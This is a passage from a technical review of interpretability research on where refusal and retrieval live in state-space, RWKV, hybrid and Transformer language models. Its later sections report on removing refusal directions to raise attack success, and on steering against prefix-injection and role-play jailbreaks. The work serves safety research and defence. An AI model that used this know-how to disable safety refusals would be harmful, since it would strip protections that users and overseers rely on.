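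In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share a step size, so the researchers looked for responsible heads. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, they found 254 specialist heads, about 5 per cent of the total, that respond strongly to the opening marker but not to the other kinds of boundary token tested. They also selected the 254 heads with the highest activation at that marker, but the two sets shared only 13 heads. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the corresponding sets shared 11.

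They then silenced each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting either the first eight tokens of a text or newlines. The table gives how much more the loss rose, in nats, than when they silenced the same number of random heads. Each extra nat divides the probability the model gives the correct token by about 2.7. A negative number means the set mattered less than random heads.

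| Model and prediction | Specialists | High-activation heads | Specialists without shared heads | High-activation heads without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

In every row, the high-activation heads had at least as large an effect as the specialists, so a researcher who tried only one selection method would have missed another, equally good candidate. The sets are less independent than their small overlap suggests. At the start of a text in the larger model, nearly all of the high-activation set's effect came from the 13 shared heads. Newlines in that model were the only case where both sets still mattered without the heads they share. But at least one set did in every row,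 so the shared heads alone cannot be the whole mechanism.

The input-dependent part of the specialists' step sizes identified them but had little to do with how they affected the output. Altering it changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the specialists' outputs changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Another group of heads gave the opening marker and newlines similar representations, but silencing that group had different effects from silencing the specialists. The caution about matched features in Transformers and SSMs therefore also applies within a single model.

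The specialists matter well beyond the start of a text. When Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a 1,024-token passage, the larger Mamba-2 retrieved it in all 30 trials, but in none after they silenced the specialists. Silencing other heads with similarly high activation did not impair retrieval.

In Mamba-1, each channel has its own step size, and the specialist channels accounted more cleanly for the effect at the start of a text. In the retrieval test, though, silencing a matched set of other highly active channels also reduced success to zero. Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing a step size forces each Mamba-2 head to handle several kinds of boundary token, which spreads the work over overlapping sets of heads. Grouping Mamba-1 channels at random did not reproduce the pattern, which is consistent with their idea, but the models also differ in head size, state size and training data. The study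 covers models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and no hybrids.

### What it would take to find a safety head in an SSM

A successful ablation shows that a behaviour depends on the ablated unit, but the behaviour may depend just as much on units that the researchers did not test. In a chain of steps, removing any one step can break the result, as with the inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2. Nor does an ablation with no effect prove that a unit is unimportant, because the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found can hide the importance of the regular ones. Patching has similar limits. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how language models interpret program code, notes that patching results depend on the choice of prompts, the size of the patched unit and the measure of success.

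If removing 20 heads from a Mamba-2 chat model raised the attack success rate from 5 to 60 per cent, those heads would be safety-critical components by the definition used so far. But they might not be the model's only safety heads, and protecting them might not protect refusal, since an attacker might get the same result by disabling 20 others. The dispute over Transformer safety heads, where different scoring methods selected different heads, suggests that this could happen with refusal as well.

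Jiang and Zhang propose a check that needs few resources. The team would choose a second set of heads by a different criterion, then remove first the heads found only in one set and then those found only in the other. If attack success rises both times, neither set is the sole location. Random sets of the same size and sets with similar activation would serve as controls.

An SSM also needs a memory test, because silencing 5 per cent of the heads in Mamba-2 stopped it from retrieving a fact from earlier in the text. An altered model might therefore answer a harmful request because it has lost the part of the prompt that made the request harmful. The team could check this by asking the altered model to repeat harmless details from prompts of the same length.

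## Removing parts of hybrid models

A hybrid model contains attention layers and recurrent layers trained together on the same data. Researchers can disable one kind, leave the other running, and see which abilities fail. Differences in training data cannot explain any contrast they find between the two kinds of layer.

The six studies that supply most of this evidence measured how well hybrids look things up in a prompt, learn from examples, answer exam questions and predict text. None of them measured refusal, so the results apply to refusal only to the extent that it depends on the same abilities.

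### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Removing one attention head from a cut-down Llama-3.1-8B reduced it to guessing on the multiple-choice test MMLU. That head belongs to a pair that Bick and colleagues call a gather head and an aggregate head. The gather head condenses each answer option into a summary at the line break that follows it. At the end of the prompt, the aggregate head, which is in a later layer, gives most of its weight to one of the summaries and copies the information the model needs to name the right letter.

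The same two heads also help with other lookups. Given a list of 20 keys with their values, the intact Llama-3.1-8B found the right value 85.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 76 per cent without the gather head and to 62 per cent without the aggregate head.

To see whether SSMs use the same mechanism, the team removed all but a few heads from the last two layers of cut-down models. They also restricted the remaining heads, so that gather heads could read only within one answer option and aggregate heads could read only the summaries. These restrictions did not lower MMLU accuracy in Llama, in the Mamba-2 model Llamba-8B or in Falcon Mamba. The SSMs needed more heads or channels because their smoother weights pick out a summary less cleanly. With one aggregate head, the cut-down Llama kept 98 per cent of its MMLU score, while Llamba needed two to reach 95 per cent and Falcon Mamba needed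 four channels to reach 86 per cent.

Hybrid models rely on their attention layers for aggregation. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues chose nine of its attention heads and blocked what they read at the last token of the prompt. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent (guessing gives 25), while scores on tests of knowledge stayed at about 70. The Mamba-2 layers, which were all still running, did not make up the loss.

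In the reverse experiment, the team put attention into an SSM. They trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama-3.1-8B one layer at a time and assembled them into a model. It scored 64 per cent on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 on MMLU, against Llama's 67. They then swapped the original attention layers back in, one at a time. Most swaps had little effect or hurt performance, but restoring layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50 per cent. Restoring a single head from that layer raised it to 44, closing about a third of the gap with Llama.

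Finally, they ranked heads by their effect on looking up values in a list and disabled the top 30 in each model. In Zamba2 they disabled only attention heads.

| Model | Type | MMLU, before and after | Knowledge tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 68.1 → 38.7 | 68.5 → 64.4 |
| Llamba-8B | Mamba-2 | 60.7 → 58.1 | 69.1 → 68.2 |
| Zamba2-7B | hybrid | 65.1 → 54.0 | 70.6 → 67.3 |

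Bick and colleagues read Llamba's small losses as redundancy, with many weak heads sharing the work that a few strong ones do in Llama. The 30 heads were not idle, however. Llamba's perplexity on a test of predicting a passage's last word rose by 82 per cent. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is 1 for perfect prediction and rises as predictions get worse.)

The Zamba2 row also looks odd beside the earlier result. Removing 30 heads left the model at 54.0 per cent, while removing only nine had left it at 34.9 per cent. The team had chosen the nine for their effect on MMLU and the 30 for their effect on a different task. As with safety heads in Transformers, the number of heads removed means little unless we know how they were chosen.

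The effect of disabling heads also depends on the format of the question. With 30 heads disabled, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.3 to 53.6 per cent on science questions in a conversational format, but only from 54.9 to 47.9 per cent on the same questions in the standard format. The comparison is rough because the two formats are scored differently. Bick and colleagues suggest that a conversation spreads the relevant text over several turns, which requires more retrieval. Chat models also receive most harmful requests in conversation.

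### Hybrids without attention

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, went further and switched off all attention. They tested RecurrentGemma at 2 and 9 billion parameters, which has two recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has seven. The models had to find one sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park in a collection of unrelated essays. The 100 prompts covered ten lengths, up to 4,096 tokens, and ten positions for the sentence.

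Without attention while writing their answers, all three models scored 0 per cent. Giving them the text and the question twice, a technique meant to help SSMs retrieve, did not restore the ability.

The researchers then kept only the k most focused heads in each attention layer. They measured focus by the entropy of a head's attention weights a_t:

H = −Σ a_t log₂ a_t

A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads it evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10. According to the paper, keeping about 15 per cent of the heads, or five of the 32 in each of Jamba's attention layers, preserved near-perfect retrieval. The exact threshold is less clear, because the paper has Jamba's accuracy collapsing at six heads per layer in one place and at four in another. RecurrentGemma-9B lost accuracy gradually before failing at two heads of 16.

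Jamba's other abilities depended on attention to very different degrees. Removing all attention lowered its score by about 42 points on MMLU but by only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. The MMLU result fits the account of Bick and colleagues, since choosing the right letter is a lookup. The GLUE result is more relevant to refusal, because judging whether a short text is positive resembles judging whether a request is harmful. Jamba did slightly worse on GLUE with five attention heads per layer than with none, so keeping badly chosen heads can disrupt the later layers more than removing attention entirely.

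Michalak and Abreu also edited the attention weights in RecurrentGemma-2B directly. The unmodified model scored only 50.3 per cent. Hiding the target sentence from attention while the model wrote its answer cut this to 3.7 per cent, and hiding everything else raised it to 85.7 per cent. When the model could attend only to the target sentence, but with equal weight on each token, it scored 3.7 per cent, the same as when the sentence was hidden. A model copying a sentence probably has to shift its attention from word to word, which a fixed, even weighting prevents. This resembles the result of flattening heads in Llama-2, though Michalak and Abreu doubt their own version of the edit.

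Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the SSM layers contribute nothing to it. When they removed attention, the hybrids scored 0 on retrieval, which shows that these models need attention to retrieve. But they never removed the SSM layers, so they did not test whether retrieval needs those too. The score of 0 also does not show that SSM layers are incapable of retrieval, since pure SSMs can retrieve from short texts. SSM layers trained alongside attention may not learn to retrieve because attention already does it.

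### Heads that carry the task

A hybrid also relies heavily on attention when it learns a task from examples. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model has to infer that it should name a capital. Researchers have found attention heads in Transformers whose output at the last token carries a summary of the task, called a function vector. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* looked for such heads in six models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including the hybrids Zamba2-1.2B and Hymba-1.5B.

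The researchers first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then took prompts with scrambled examples, which give the model little idea of the task, and replaced the head's output with that average, ā:

effect = z(correct answer | head output = ā) − z(correct answer)

where z is the logit. A head has a large effect if its average output alone tells the model what to do.

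For tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals or translating words, the heads with the largest effects were mostly attention heads in both hybrids. This is partly because Hymba has 25 attention heads for every Mamba head. But Zamba2 has only 192 attention heads and 2,368 Mamba-2 heads, so head counts don't explain the result there. The team also tested the hybrids without examples, adding the averages to their strongest heads. Adding them to attention heads improved the answers considerably, while adding them to Mamba heads barely helped.

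Even so, the Mamba path still mattered. In Hymba, neutralising the Mamba head in the first layer hurt performance on these tasks more than neutralising any other head. That head may supply something all tasks need, so a search for task-specific heads would miss it.

A second group of 16 datasets required the model to understand a passage, and five of them concerned hate speech. These five are the closest any of the hybrid studies comes to safety, though labelling text as hateful is different from declining a request. Across the 16 datasets, the effects spread over more heads, and adding the averages helped less reliably. Adding them to Mamba heads lowered scores in both hybrids. But Zamba2 had learned little from the examples in the first place, scoring 35.0 with 16 correct examples and 34.5 with none. These results may reflect a small model's limits more than where it handles hateful text.

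### Switching off one kind of layer

Removing the recurrent part of a hybrid model does much more damage than removing the attention part. Borobia and colleagues switched off every recurrent component, and separately every attention component, in two base models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Without the recurrent part | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
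| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

Both models rely far more on their recurrent part than on attention to predict ordinary text. This difference does not appear in their MMLU scores, because removing either part lowers accuracy to the level of guessing or below. Qwen fell from 48.9 per cent to 25.0 without its recurrent layers and to 21.4 without attention. Falcon fell from 56.8 per cent to 22.4 without its recurrent part and to 22.8 without attention.

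The team compared these removals with the removal of random layers. Average accuracy over five benchmarks hardly differed, so it depended more on how much they removed than on which kind. For perplexity, they report that removing Qwen's six attention layers did 66 times less damage than removing six random layers. But that figure depends largely on one of the five random trials, which removed layer 0 and raised perplexity to 204,370. The other four trials averaged about 350, which is better than the 625 without attention.

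The control was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a Transformer from the same developer as the hybrid. Removing six of its 24 layers at random multiplied its perplexity by about 640,000, compared with 5,400 for the hybrid. Hybrids may therefore tolerate damage better, but both models were useless after the removals, and the comparison covers only one model of each type.

A layer's depth mattered as much as its kind. Switching off the Mamba-2 path in the first third of Falcon cut MMLU to 25.5 per cent, while switching it off in the last third left the score at 53.8. For grade-school mathematics, attention mattered most in the middle third, where switching it off cut the score from 40 per cent to 0 on a small sample of questions. Lee and colleagues also found that the start of the network was critical in small hybrids they had trained on identical data. Removing the first block lowered performance on recall tasks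 by up to 90 per cent. Within a block, the most important component in sequential hybrids was the first one, whichever kind it was, and in parallel hybrids it was the layer that merges the two paths.

An early recurrent layer could therefore look safety-critical in a hybrid only because the model can do almost nothing without it.

The relative importance of attention and state-space components also varies with the design. In *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, Koutsiaris (2026) obtained a perplexity of 315 with attention alone and 239 with the SSM alone. *Long-Context Modeling via GSS-Transformer Hybrid Architecture with Learnable Mixing* (2026) reports that attention mattered more in another small parallel hybrid, where removing it raised perplexity by 4.27 points and removing the state-space part raised it by 0.40. Koutsiaris ran each variant only once and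 cautions against general conclusions. Still, the contrast is a reason not to generalize Borobia and colleagues' figures to all hybrids.

### Recurrent layers build the attention query

If attention does the retrieving in a hybrid, it still needs a query that tells it what to look for. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that the recurrent layers supply this query. The paper calls these layers linear attention, a term it uses for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2.

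Their prompts contained a small dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one of the keys. They studied Qwen3.5 models and the Mamba-2 hybrids of the Granite 4.0 line. In Qwen3.5-9B, the recurrent layers come in eight blocks of three, with an attention layer after each block.

Zeng and colleagues first cut the network short at different depths. Retrieval stayed at chance until they included attention layer 19, then jumped to two-thirds of the full model's performance. They call this layer the reader. So far, the result agrees with Michalak and Abreu's.

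They then zeroed the output of one recurrent block at a time, leaving all the attention layers and MLPs in place. Without the first block, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.01. Removing just the first layer of that block lowered accuracy to 0.05. The block's contribution to this task was simple, though, since a fixed linear map applied to each token separately restored accuracy to 1.00. The block appears to keep each word's identity in a form that later layers can use.

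Removing the block just before the reader, called the Address block, had a different effect. The reader's attention to the correct dictionary entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. Someone relying on removal alone would have concluded that this block was unimportant.

Transplanting a block's output from one prompt to another gave the opposite impression. The researchers took pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, such as one about bananas and one about ginger. At the last token of the ginger prompt, they replaced the Address block's output with its output from the banana prompt. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model then answered the other prompt's question, giving the value for banana instead of ginger in this example. Transplanting any other block's output had no effect.

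In the first of two further experiments, the team recomputed the reader's attention with either its query or its keys taken from a run without the Address block. They measured selectivity, meaning how much more attention, on a logarithmic scale, the right entry received than the others. Selectivity fell from 5.45 to 1.36 with the altered query, but only to 4.80 with the altered keys. The block therefore mainly affects the reader's query and has little effect on the keys of the dictionary entries.

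The second experiment ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the block's recurrent state from one to the other, and let the model process the final token by itself. This redirected the answer in 99 per cent of cases. Giving the block the other prompt's input at the final token, while leaving its own state unchanged, never redirected it. So the state already holds the target of the search before the model processes the final token.

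The mechanism evidently works across architectures, even though Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 update their states by different rules. Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite's Address blocks with Qwen's, using linear maps to translate between the two models' activations and leaving both models' weights unchanged. Accuracy rose from 0.01 without the block to 0.92 with Qwen's in the smaller pair of models, and from 0.00 to 0.94 in the larger pair. The reverse swap worked in the smaller pair (0.95) but poorly in the larger one, where accuracy reached 0.46, compared with 0.35 without any block and 0.75 for the intact model cut off after the reader.

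Larger models spread the computation over more blocks. The next table shows accuracy after removing all the Address blocks in a Qwen3.5 model, and the share of answers redirected by transplanting them together.

| Model | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
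| 35B (3B active) | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The 9B figure for removal is below the 1.00 given earlier because the model did worse with one of the other prompt formats. The 27B model can do without the blocks entirely, yet they still control almost every answer. In the two largest models, no single block can redirect the answer, so testing blocks one by one would not identify any of them.

This is strong causal evidence, but for a narrow task. The dictionary is short, and the researchers began the model's reply with words like "The value of mango is", which repeat the key just before the answer, so the recurrent state has to hold the target for only a few tokens. The experiment doesn't test whether it could hold one for thousands, as a real conversation might require. The result does refute the idea that the two kinds of layer work as independent modules, because the recurrent layers help determine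 what attention looks up.

### Refusal as lookup and refusal as summary

These results fit the expectation that refusals requiring exact lookup depend on a hybrid's few attention layers. In the chatbot with 80 rules in its instructions, disabling a few specific attention heads could make the model fail to apply the rule that forbids a request while still writing fluently. In Zamba2-7B, disabling nine heads was enough to cause a similar failure on MMLU.

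The findings of Zeng and colleagues imply a second point of failure. If a recurrent layer built the wrong query, the attention heads could fetch the wrong rule even while working correctly. A defence that protected only the attention heads would not prevent this.

There is no such reason to expect a refusal to concentrate in attention when it needs only a summary judgement, such as "this person wants to build a bomb". Jamba's modest loss on GLUE suggests that a hybrid can make simple judgements about short texts without any attention. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes a theoretical reason to expect recurrent layers to be good at this, since they are suited to building up and updating a state as a text unfolds. A running impression of a user's intentions is one such state. However, these experiments do not show where a trained hybrid would form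 the judgement.

The difference between removing a block and transplanting its contents matters for both kinds of refusal. Even if a hybrid still refuses after researchers remove a block, the block's contents might be able to override the other layers, as the contents of the Address blocks do. Researchers could test this directly by copying a block's recurrent state from a run on a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful prompt of the same length, then counting how often the model still refuses.

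Some of these teams could have run such a test with little extra work. Bick and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Zamba2-7B, and Zeng and colleagues prompted their models in chat format. Borobia and colleagues, however, used base models, which have no refusal training to disrupt. Zamba2 is the hybrid in which researchers have tested refusal directly.

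## Testing refusal directly across four architecture families

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, preprint, September 2026) tests refusal in six open models: two Transformers (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), two pure SSMs (Falcon-Mamba-7B and Falcon3-Mamba-7B), the recurrent RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2-7B. No other team appears to have published a replication or critique yet, so the results depend on one group's experiments.

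They conclude that all four families share a single representation of refusal, which needs only a rotation to fit a new model. Their experiments show that refusal depends on a direction in models without attention heads. It is harder to establish that the direction is the same across families, and the rotation is weaker evidence for this than they suggest.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

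Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so Llama's refusal direction is useless in Falcon-Mamba without conversion. In the study, an unconverted direction was nearly perpendicular to the target model's own, with a cosine similarity of 0.01. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) took a refusal vector from a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and applied it unconverted to Llama-3-8B. According to Bosco and Srinivasan, the vector did not transfer.

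They therefore fitted a map. They ran two models on the same harmful and harmless prompts, about 250 in most cases, and took one activation per prompt from each model. After rescaling every coordinate to the same spread, they stored the activations as the columns of two matrices, X_s for the source model and X_t for the target. They then looked for the matrix R that brings the two closest together:

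minimise ‖R X_s − X_t‖ subject to RᵀR = I

The condition lets R turn the space but not stretch it, so all lengths and angles stay the same. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

X_t X_sᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

R = U Vᵀ

Each column v of V is a direction in the source model, paired with a column u of U, which is a direction in the target model. The first pair varies together most strongly over the prompts, and R maps each v to its paired u. To transfer a refusal direction, the researchers compute it in Llama as usual and multiply it by R.

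They also fitted a ridge map, a linear map that can stretch the space as well as rotate it. In their tests, such a map could make even a random direction resemble the target's refusal direction, with cosines of up to 0.515. They prefer the rotation as evidence because they think it cannot create a refusal direction that the two models do not share.

### Attack success after removal

To test causation, the researchers removed the carried-over refusal direction from the target model and counted the harmful requests it then answered. The requests contained no jailbreak wording, and an AI judge, Llama-Guard-3, assessed the replies. As a control, the researchers removed a random direction perpendicular to the refusal direction. The table gives attack success with directions carried over from Llama by the rotation.

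| Model and place of removal | Before removal | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Falcon-Mamba gives the cleanest result. The random direction made no difference, and the altered model still wrote coherent text. A direction from Mistral had almost the same effect (45.0 per cent) as the one from Llama, and removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5 per cent. A pure SSM can therefore depend on a single direction for much of its refusal, as Transformers do. The dependence is partial, because the model still gave no harmful help on 56 per cent of the requests.

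The RWKV-6 results are harder to interpret. The model's time-mix layer passes information between tokens, and removing even a random direction from its output made the model answer about a third of the requests. Removing the refusal direction had a larger effect, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, but the gap is much narrower than in Falcon-Mamba. Two human raters who labelled a small sample saw a wider gap, with harmful help in 17 of 28 replies after removing the refusal direction and in 1 of 17 after removing the random one.

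The judge disagreed with the raters' consensus on 5 of 97 replies, each time calling a safe reply harmful. Bosco and Srinivasan point out that this makes their defence results conservative. In the removal tests, the same error inflates attack success, although it also inflates the random control. A simple keyword check errs in the opposite direction. It put RWKV-6's attack success after removal at only 28.3 per cent, because it counted many replies that opened with an apology and then helped as refusals.

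Directions also transferred from SSMs to Transformers, but only through the ridge map. The attack success rate on Llama rose from 2.5 to 79.0 per cent when the researchers removed a direction carried over from Falcon-Mamba, compared with 50.5 per cent when they removed Llama's own direction and 8.0 per cent for a random one. On Mistral, it rose from 26.5 to 60.0 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for a random direction. When they used the rotation to carry a direction into Mistral, the rate reached 92.5 per cent, but they discarded that result because only 3 per cent of the replies were coherent.

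### Why Zamba2 is awkward for an attention-based account

In Zamba2, removing the refusal direction from the Mamba outputs left the model answering nearly everything, while removing it from the attention outputs raised attack success by less than eight points. If refusal sat mainly in the attention layers, removal there should have done the most damage. The confidence interval for attack success after attention removal, 11.9 to 22.8 per cent, overlaps the interval for removing a random direction, 5.5 to 14.0. Human raters found 2 harmful replies among 14 after attention removal and 1 among 15 in the control, which also do not establish whether the removal had an effect.

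The first intervention on the Mamba outputs was too strong. It raised attack success to 100 per cent with the refusal direction and 85 per cent with a random one, and it left much of the text incoherent. The figures in the table come from a weaker intervention. At an even weaker setting, every reply was coherent, and attack success was 60.0 per cent with the refusal direction and 5.0 per cent with the random one, so general damage cannot explain the Mamba result.

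This pattern differs from that of retrieval, which depends on the attention layers in hybrids. It fits the expectation that refusing a short, plainly harmful request requires only an overall judgement, which a recurrent layer can carry.

But the two removals also differed in depth and strength. The Mamba removal acted on a band of early layers, and the attention removal mostly on later ones. In the hybrids that Borobia and colleagues studied, depth mattered as much as the kind of layer. A fairer comparison would change Mamba and attention outputs at neighbouring depths by the same amount.

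Removing one direction from attention's output also leaves the rest of that output in place. The heads could still pass on evidence of harm along other directions, and the Mamba layers could turn it into a refusal. Weng and colleagues found a similar division of labour between attention and MLPs in Transformers. Later layers may also compensate for the removal, as Yin and colleagues caution. The weak result therefore shows that refusal does not have to pass along this direction at the attention outputs, but not that refusal can happen without attention.

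Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that Mamba matters more because Zamba2 has more Mamba layers. They count 68 Mamba layers and 13 layers with attention, which share just two sets of weights. At each layer, they measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts relative to the size of the activations. The average gap was 0.37 in a Mamba layer and 0.28 in an attention layer. Summed over all layers, the gap was 24.9 for Mamba and 3.6 for attention.

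The sum describes the whole model, but it cannot explain why the removal had so large an effect, because the intervention touched only a few of the 68 Mamba layers. *CRANE* (2026), a paper on editing model weights, shows a better way to compare unequal numbers of layers. One of its models has 36 linear-attention layers and 12 full-attention layers, so the paper gives each linear-attention layer a third of the edit that a full-attention layer receives. Per layer, Zamba2's two kinds of layer differ only modestly.

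The order also reversed when the researchers added the refusal direction instead of removing it. One jailbreak succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time. Adding the direction at the attention output reduced that rate to 0.0 per cent, while adding it at the Mamba output reduced the rate to 5.0 per cent. So the attention output can trigger refusal even though refusal hardly depends on it. Zeng and colleagues found a similar gap with the Address blocks in hybrid retrieval.

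### Where harm is readable in Falcon-Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan also trained a linear probe for harm on each input-dependent part of the selective SSM and on the layer's output. They tested the probes on harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording and length. A probe given only such surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54 on these prompts. The harm probes scored 0.95 on the step size Δ, 0.79 on B, 0.78 on C and 0.99 on the layer's output.

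The step size Δ scores higher than B and C partly because it has more values. In Falcon-Mamba, Δ has 8,192 values per token in each layer, while B and C have 16 each. A probe with 8,192 inputs can find far more patterns than one with 16, so these scores do not show that harm affects Δ more than B or C. Reducing Δ to 16 numbers before probing would make the comparison fairer.

Harm was also detectable from Δ in five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99. The signal was present before any refusal training, as it was in the Transformers that Weng and colleagues studied.

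To test whether refusal needs the signal in Δ, the researchers replaced Δ with its overall average, a constant value, so that the fading no longer depended on the text. Harm remained perfectly readable at the output, and the refusal rate rose from 91.7 to 95.8 per cent, or one more refusal in 24 replies. Freezing B lowered the rate to 83.3 per cent, two fewer refusals than the original 22. The researchers conclude that Δ carries the harm signal but does not control refusal. Jiang and Zhang had found a similar gap with the step sizes of Mamba-2.

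The result is evidence that, at least in short requests, a model need not choose small step sizes around a harmful phrase to preserve it. In a short prompt, the model loses little between the harmful words and the reply, so a constant fading rate may be enough. The effect might be quite different if 2,000 harmless words followed the request. The paper's description omits how many of the 64 layers the researchers froze. If they froze only some, the others could have compensated.

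### The write-site claim

Bosco and Srinivasan's second main claim is that a refusal direction should be estimated at a write site, before a layer's output joins the residual stream. They tested this against prefix injection, a jailbreak that pushes a model to open its reply as if it had agreed to help. A probe reads the prompt, and if it detects harm, a gate adds the model's own refusal direction while the model replies.

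| Model | Write site | Attack success without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | layer output | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral | attention output | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama | attention output | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 | time-mix output | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2 | attention output | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2 | Mamba output | 31.7% | 5.0% |

The RWKV-6 row covers only 40 prompts, and its confidence intervals overlap. In a separate test that scaled the push to the size of the activations, attack success in RWKV-6 fell to 17.5 per cent, while a random direction raised it to 82.5 per cent.

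A direction estimated in the residual stream did much worse. In Falcon-Mamba, it produced an attack success rate of 100 per cent, but about nine in ten replies to harmful prompts were incoherent. The judge counted much of this incoherent text as compliance, so the rate reflects damage to the model more than real compliance.

The comparison was confounded because activations in the residual stream are about 8 times as large as a layer's output in Falcon-Mamba and 28 times as large in Mistral, so the same push is relatively much weaker there. The researchers therefore ran a matched-strength control that varied one thing at a time. When they kept the write-site direction and the absolute strength fixed, pushing at the write site and pushing in the residual stream both gave 6.0 per cent in Falcon-Mamba. In Mistral, they gave 15.0 and 23.0 per cent respectively, with overlapping intervals. Pushing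 in the residual stream with a direction estimated there gave 100.0 per cent in Falcon-Mamba and 48.0 per cent in Mistral. The results therefore depended on where the researchers estimated the direction, and little on where they added it.

For Falcon-Mamba, the equality follows from the architecture, as they note. A Mamba block adds nothing but its output f to the stream r, so

r + (f + αû) = (r + f) + αû

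where û is the direction and α the strength. The two pushes are the same operation. Mistral gives the more informative comparison, and there the two places matched only at the chosen strength. At other strengths, either could do better.

Attention outputs are not special as write sites. In Llama, a direction estimated at the MLP outputs worked about as well, cutting attack success from 27.5 to 2.5 per cent. In Mistral it worked much better, cutting attack success from 100 to 0 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the attention output in the same series of tests. An MLP processes each token separately, so a usable refusal direction need not come from a component that mixes tokens. This result is consistent with the large role of MLPs in Weng and colleagues' models.

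In Falcon-Mamba, the researchers steered only the shortcut term D x_t, which bypasses the recurrent state, toward refusal. Attack success fell from 100 to 17.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13.3 to 43.3 per cent. Successful steering at one point in the network therefore does not show that the model computes refusal there.

### The tension with earlier residual-stream steering

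The write-site claim appears to conflict with earlier work. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions from the residual stream, and those directions controlled refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* builds on that finding and describes refusal in three stages. Early and middle layers determine whether to refuse, middle layers write the result into the residual stream along the refusal direction, and later layers use it. On this account, the residual stream is the natural place to look for refusal directions.

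The conflict is smaller when the strength of the push is taken into account. When Bosco and Srinivasan tried weaker pushes, residual-stream directions also worked, over a narrow range. In Llama, a direction estimated in the residual stream lowered attack success from 27.5 to 7.5 per cent with every reply coherent, while the direction from the attention output could not get below 20.0 per cent without losing coherence. With 40 prompts, that is a difference between 3 and 8 harmful replies, which is too small to favour the residual stream but hardly supports a rule against using it. Write-site directions did better in Mistral and Falcon-Mamba. The evidence therefore favours a more modest claim, that write-site directions usually work over a wider range of strengths.

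The two teams also took activations from different tokens. Arditi and colleagues used the tokens after the user's instruction, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan averaged over the prompt. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. An average over the whole prompt may pick up more of the harmfulness direction than the refusal direction. If so, the choice of tokens would explain part of the trouble with the residual stream, and using the later tokens at both sites would reveal this.

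The residual stream may also mix refusal with other things. The researchers measured the direction that a role-playing jailbreak adds to a prompt. In Mistral, its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.74 in the residual stream and −0.11 at the attention output. Pushing along the residual-stream refusal direction could therefore strengthen the assumed persona along with the refusal. This may be the study's best argument for using write sites, although the researchers made this comparison in only two Transformers.

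The choice of the residual stream may also have contributed to the weak effect of refusal steering on Mamba in Paulo and colleagues' experiments.

### What the rotation adds

Bosco and Srinivasan treat the success of the rotation as proof that the models share a refusal representation. But a rotation can send any single direction to any other, so reaching the right one supports their conclusion only if the fitting would not have produced the match anyway.

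Suppose that the two models do no more than separate the two kinds of prompt. Llama's activation is +a for a harmful prompt and −a for a harmless one, plus noise, and Falcon-Mamba's is +b or −b, plus noise. Over N prompts, the product that determines the rotation is then

X_t X_sᵀ ≈ N b aᵀ

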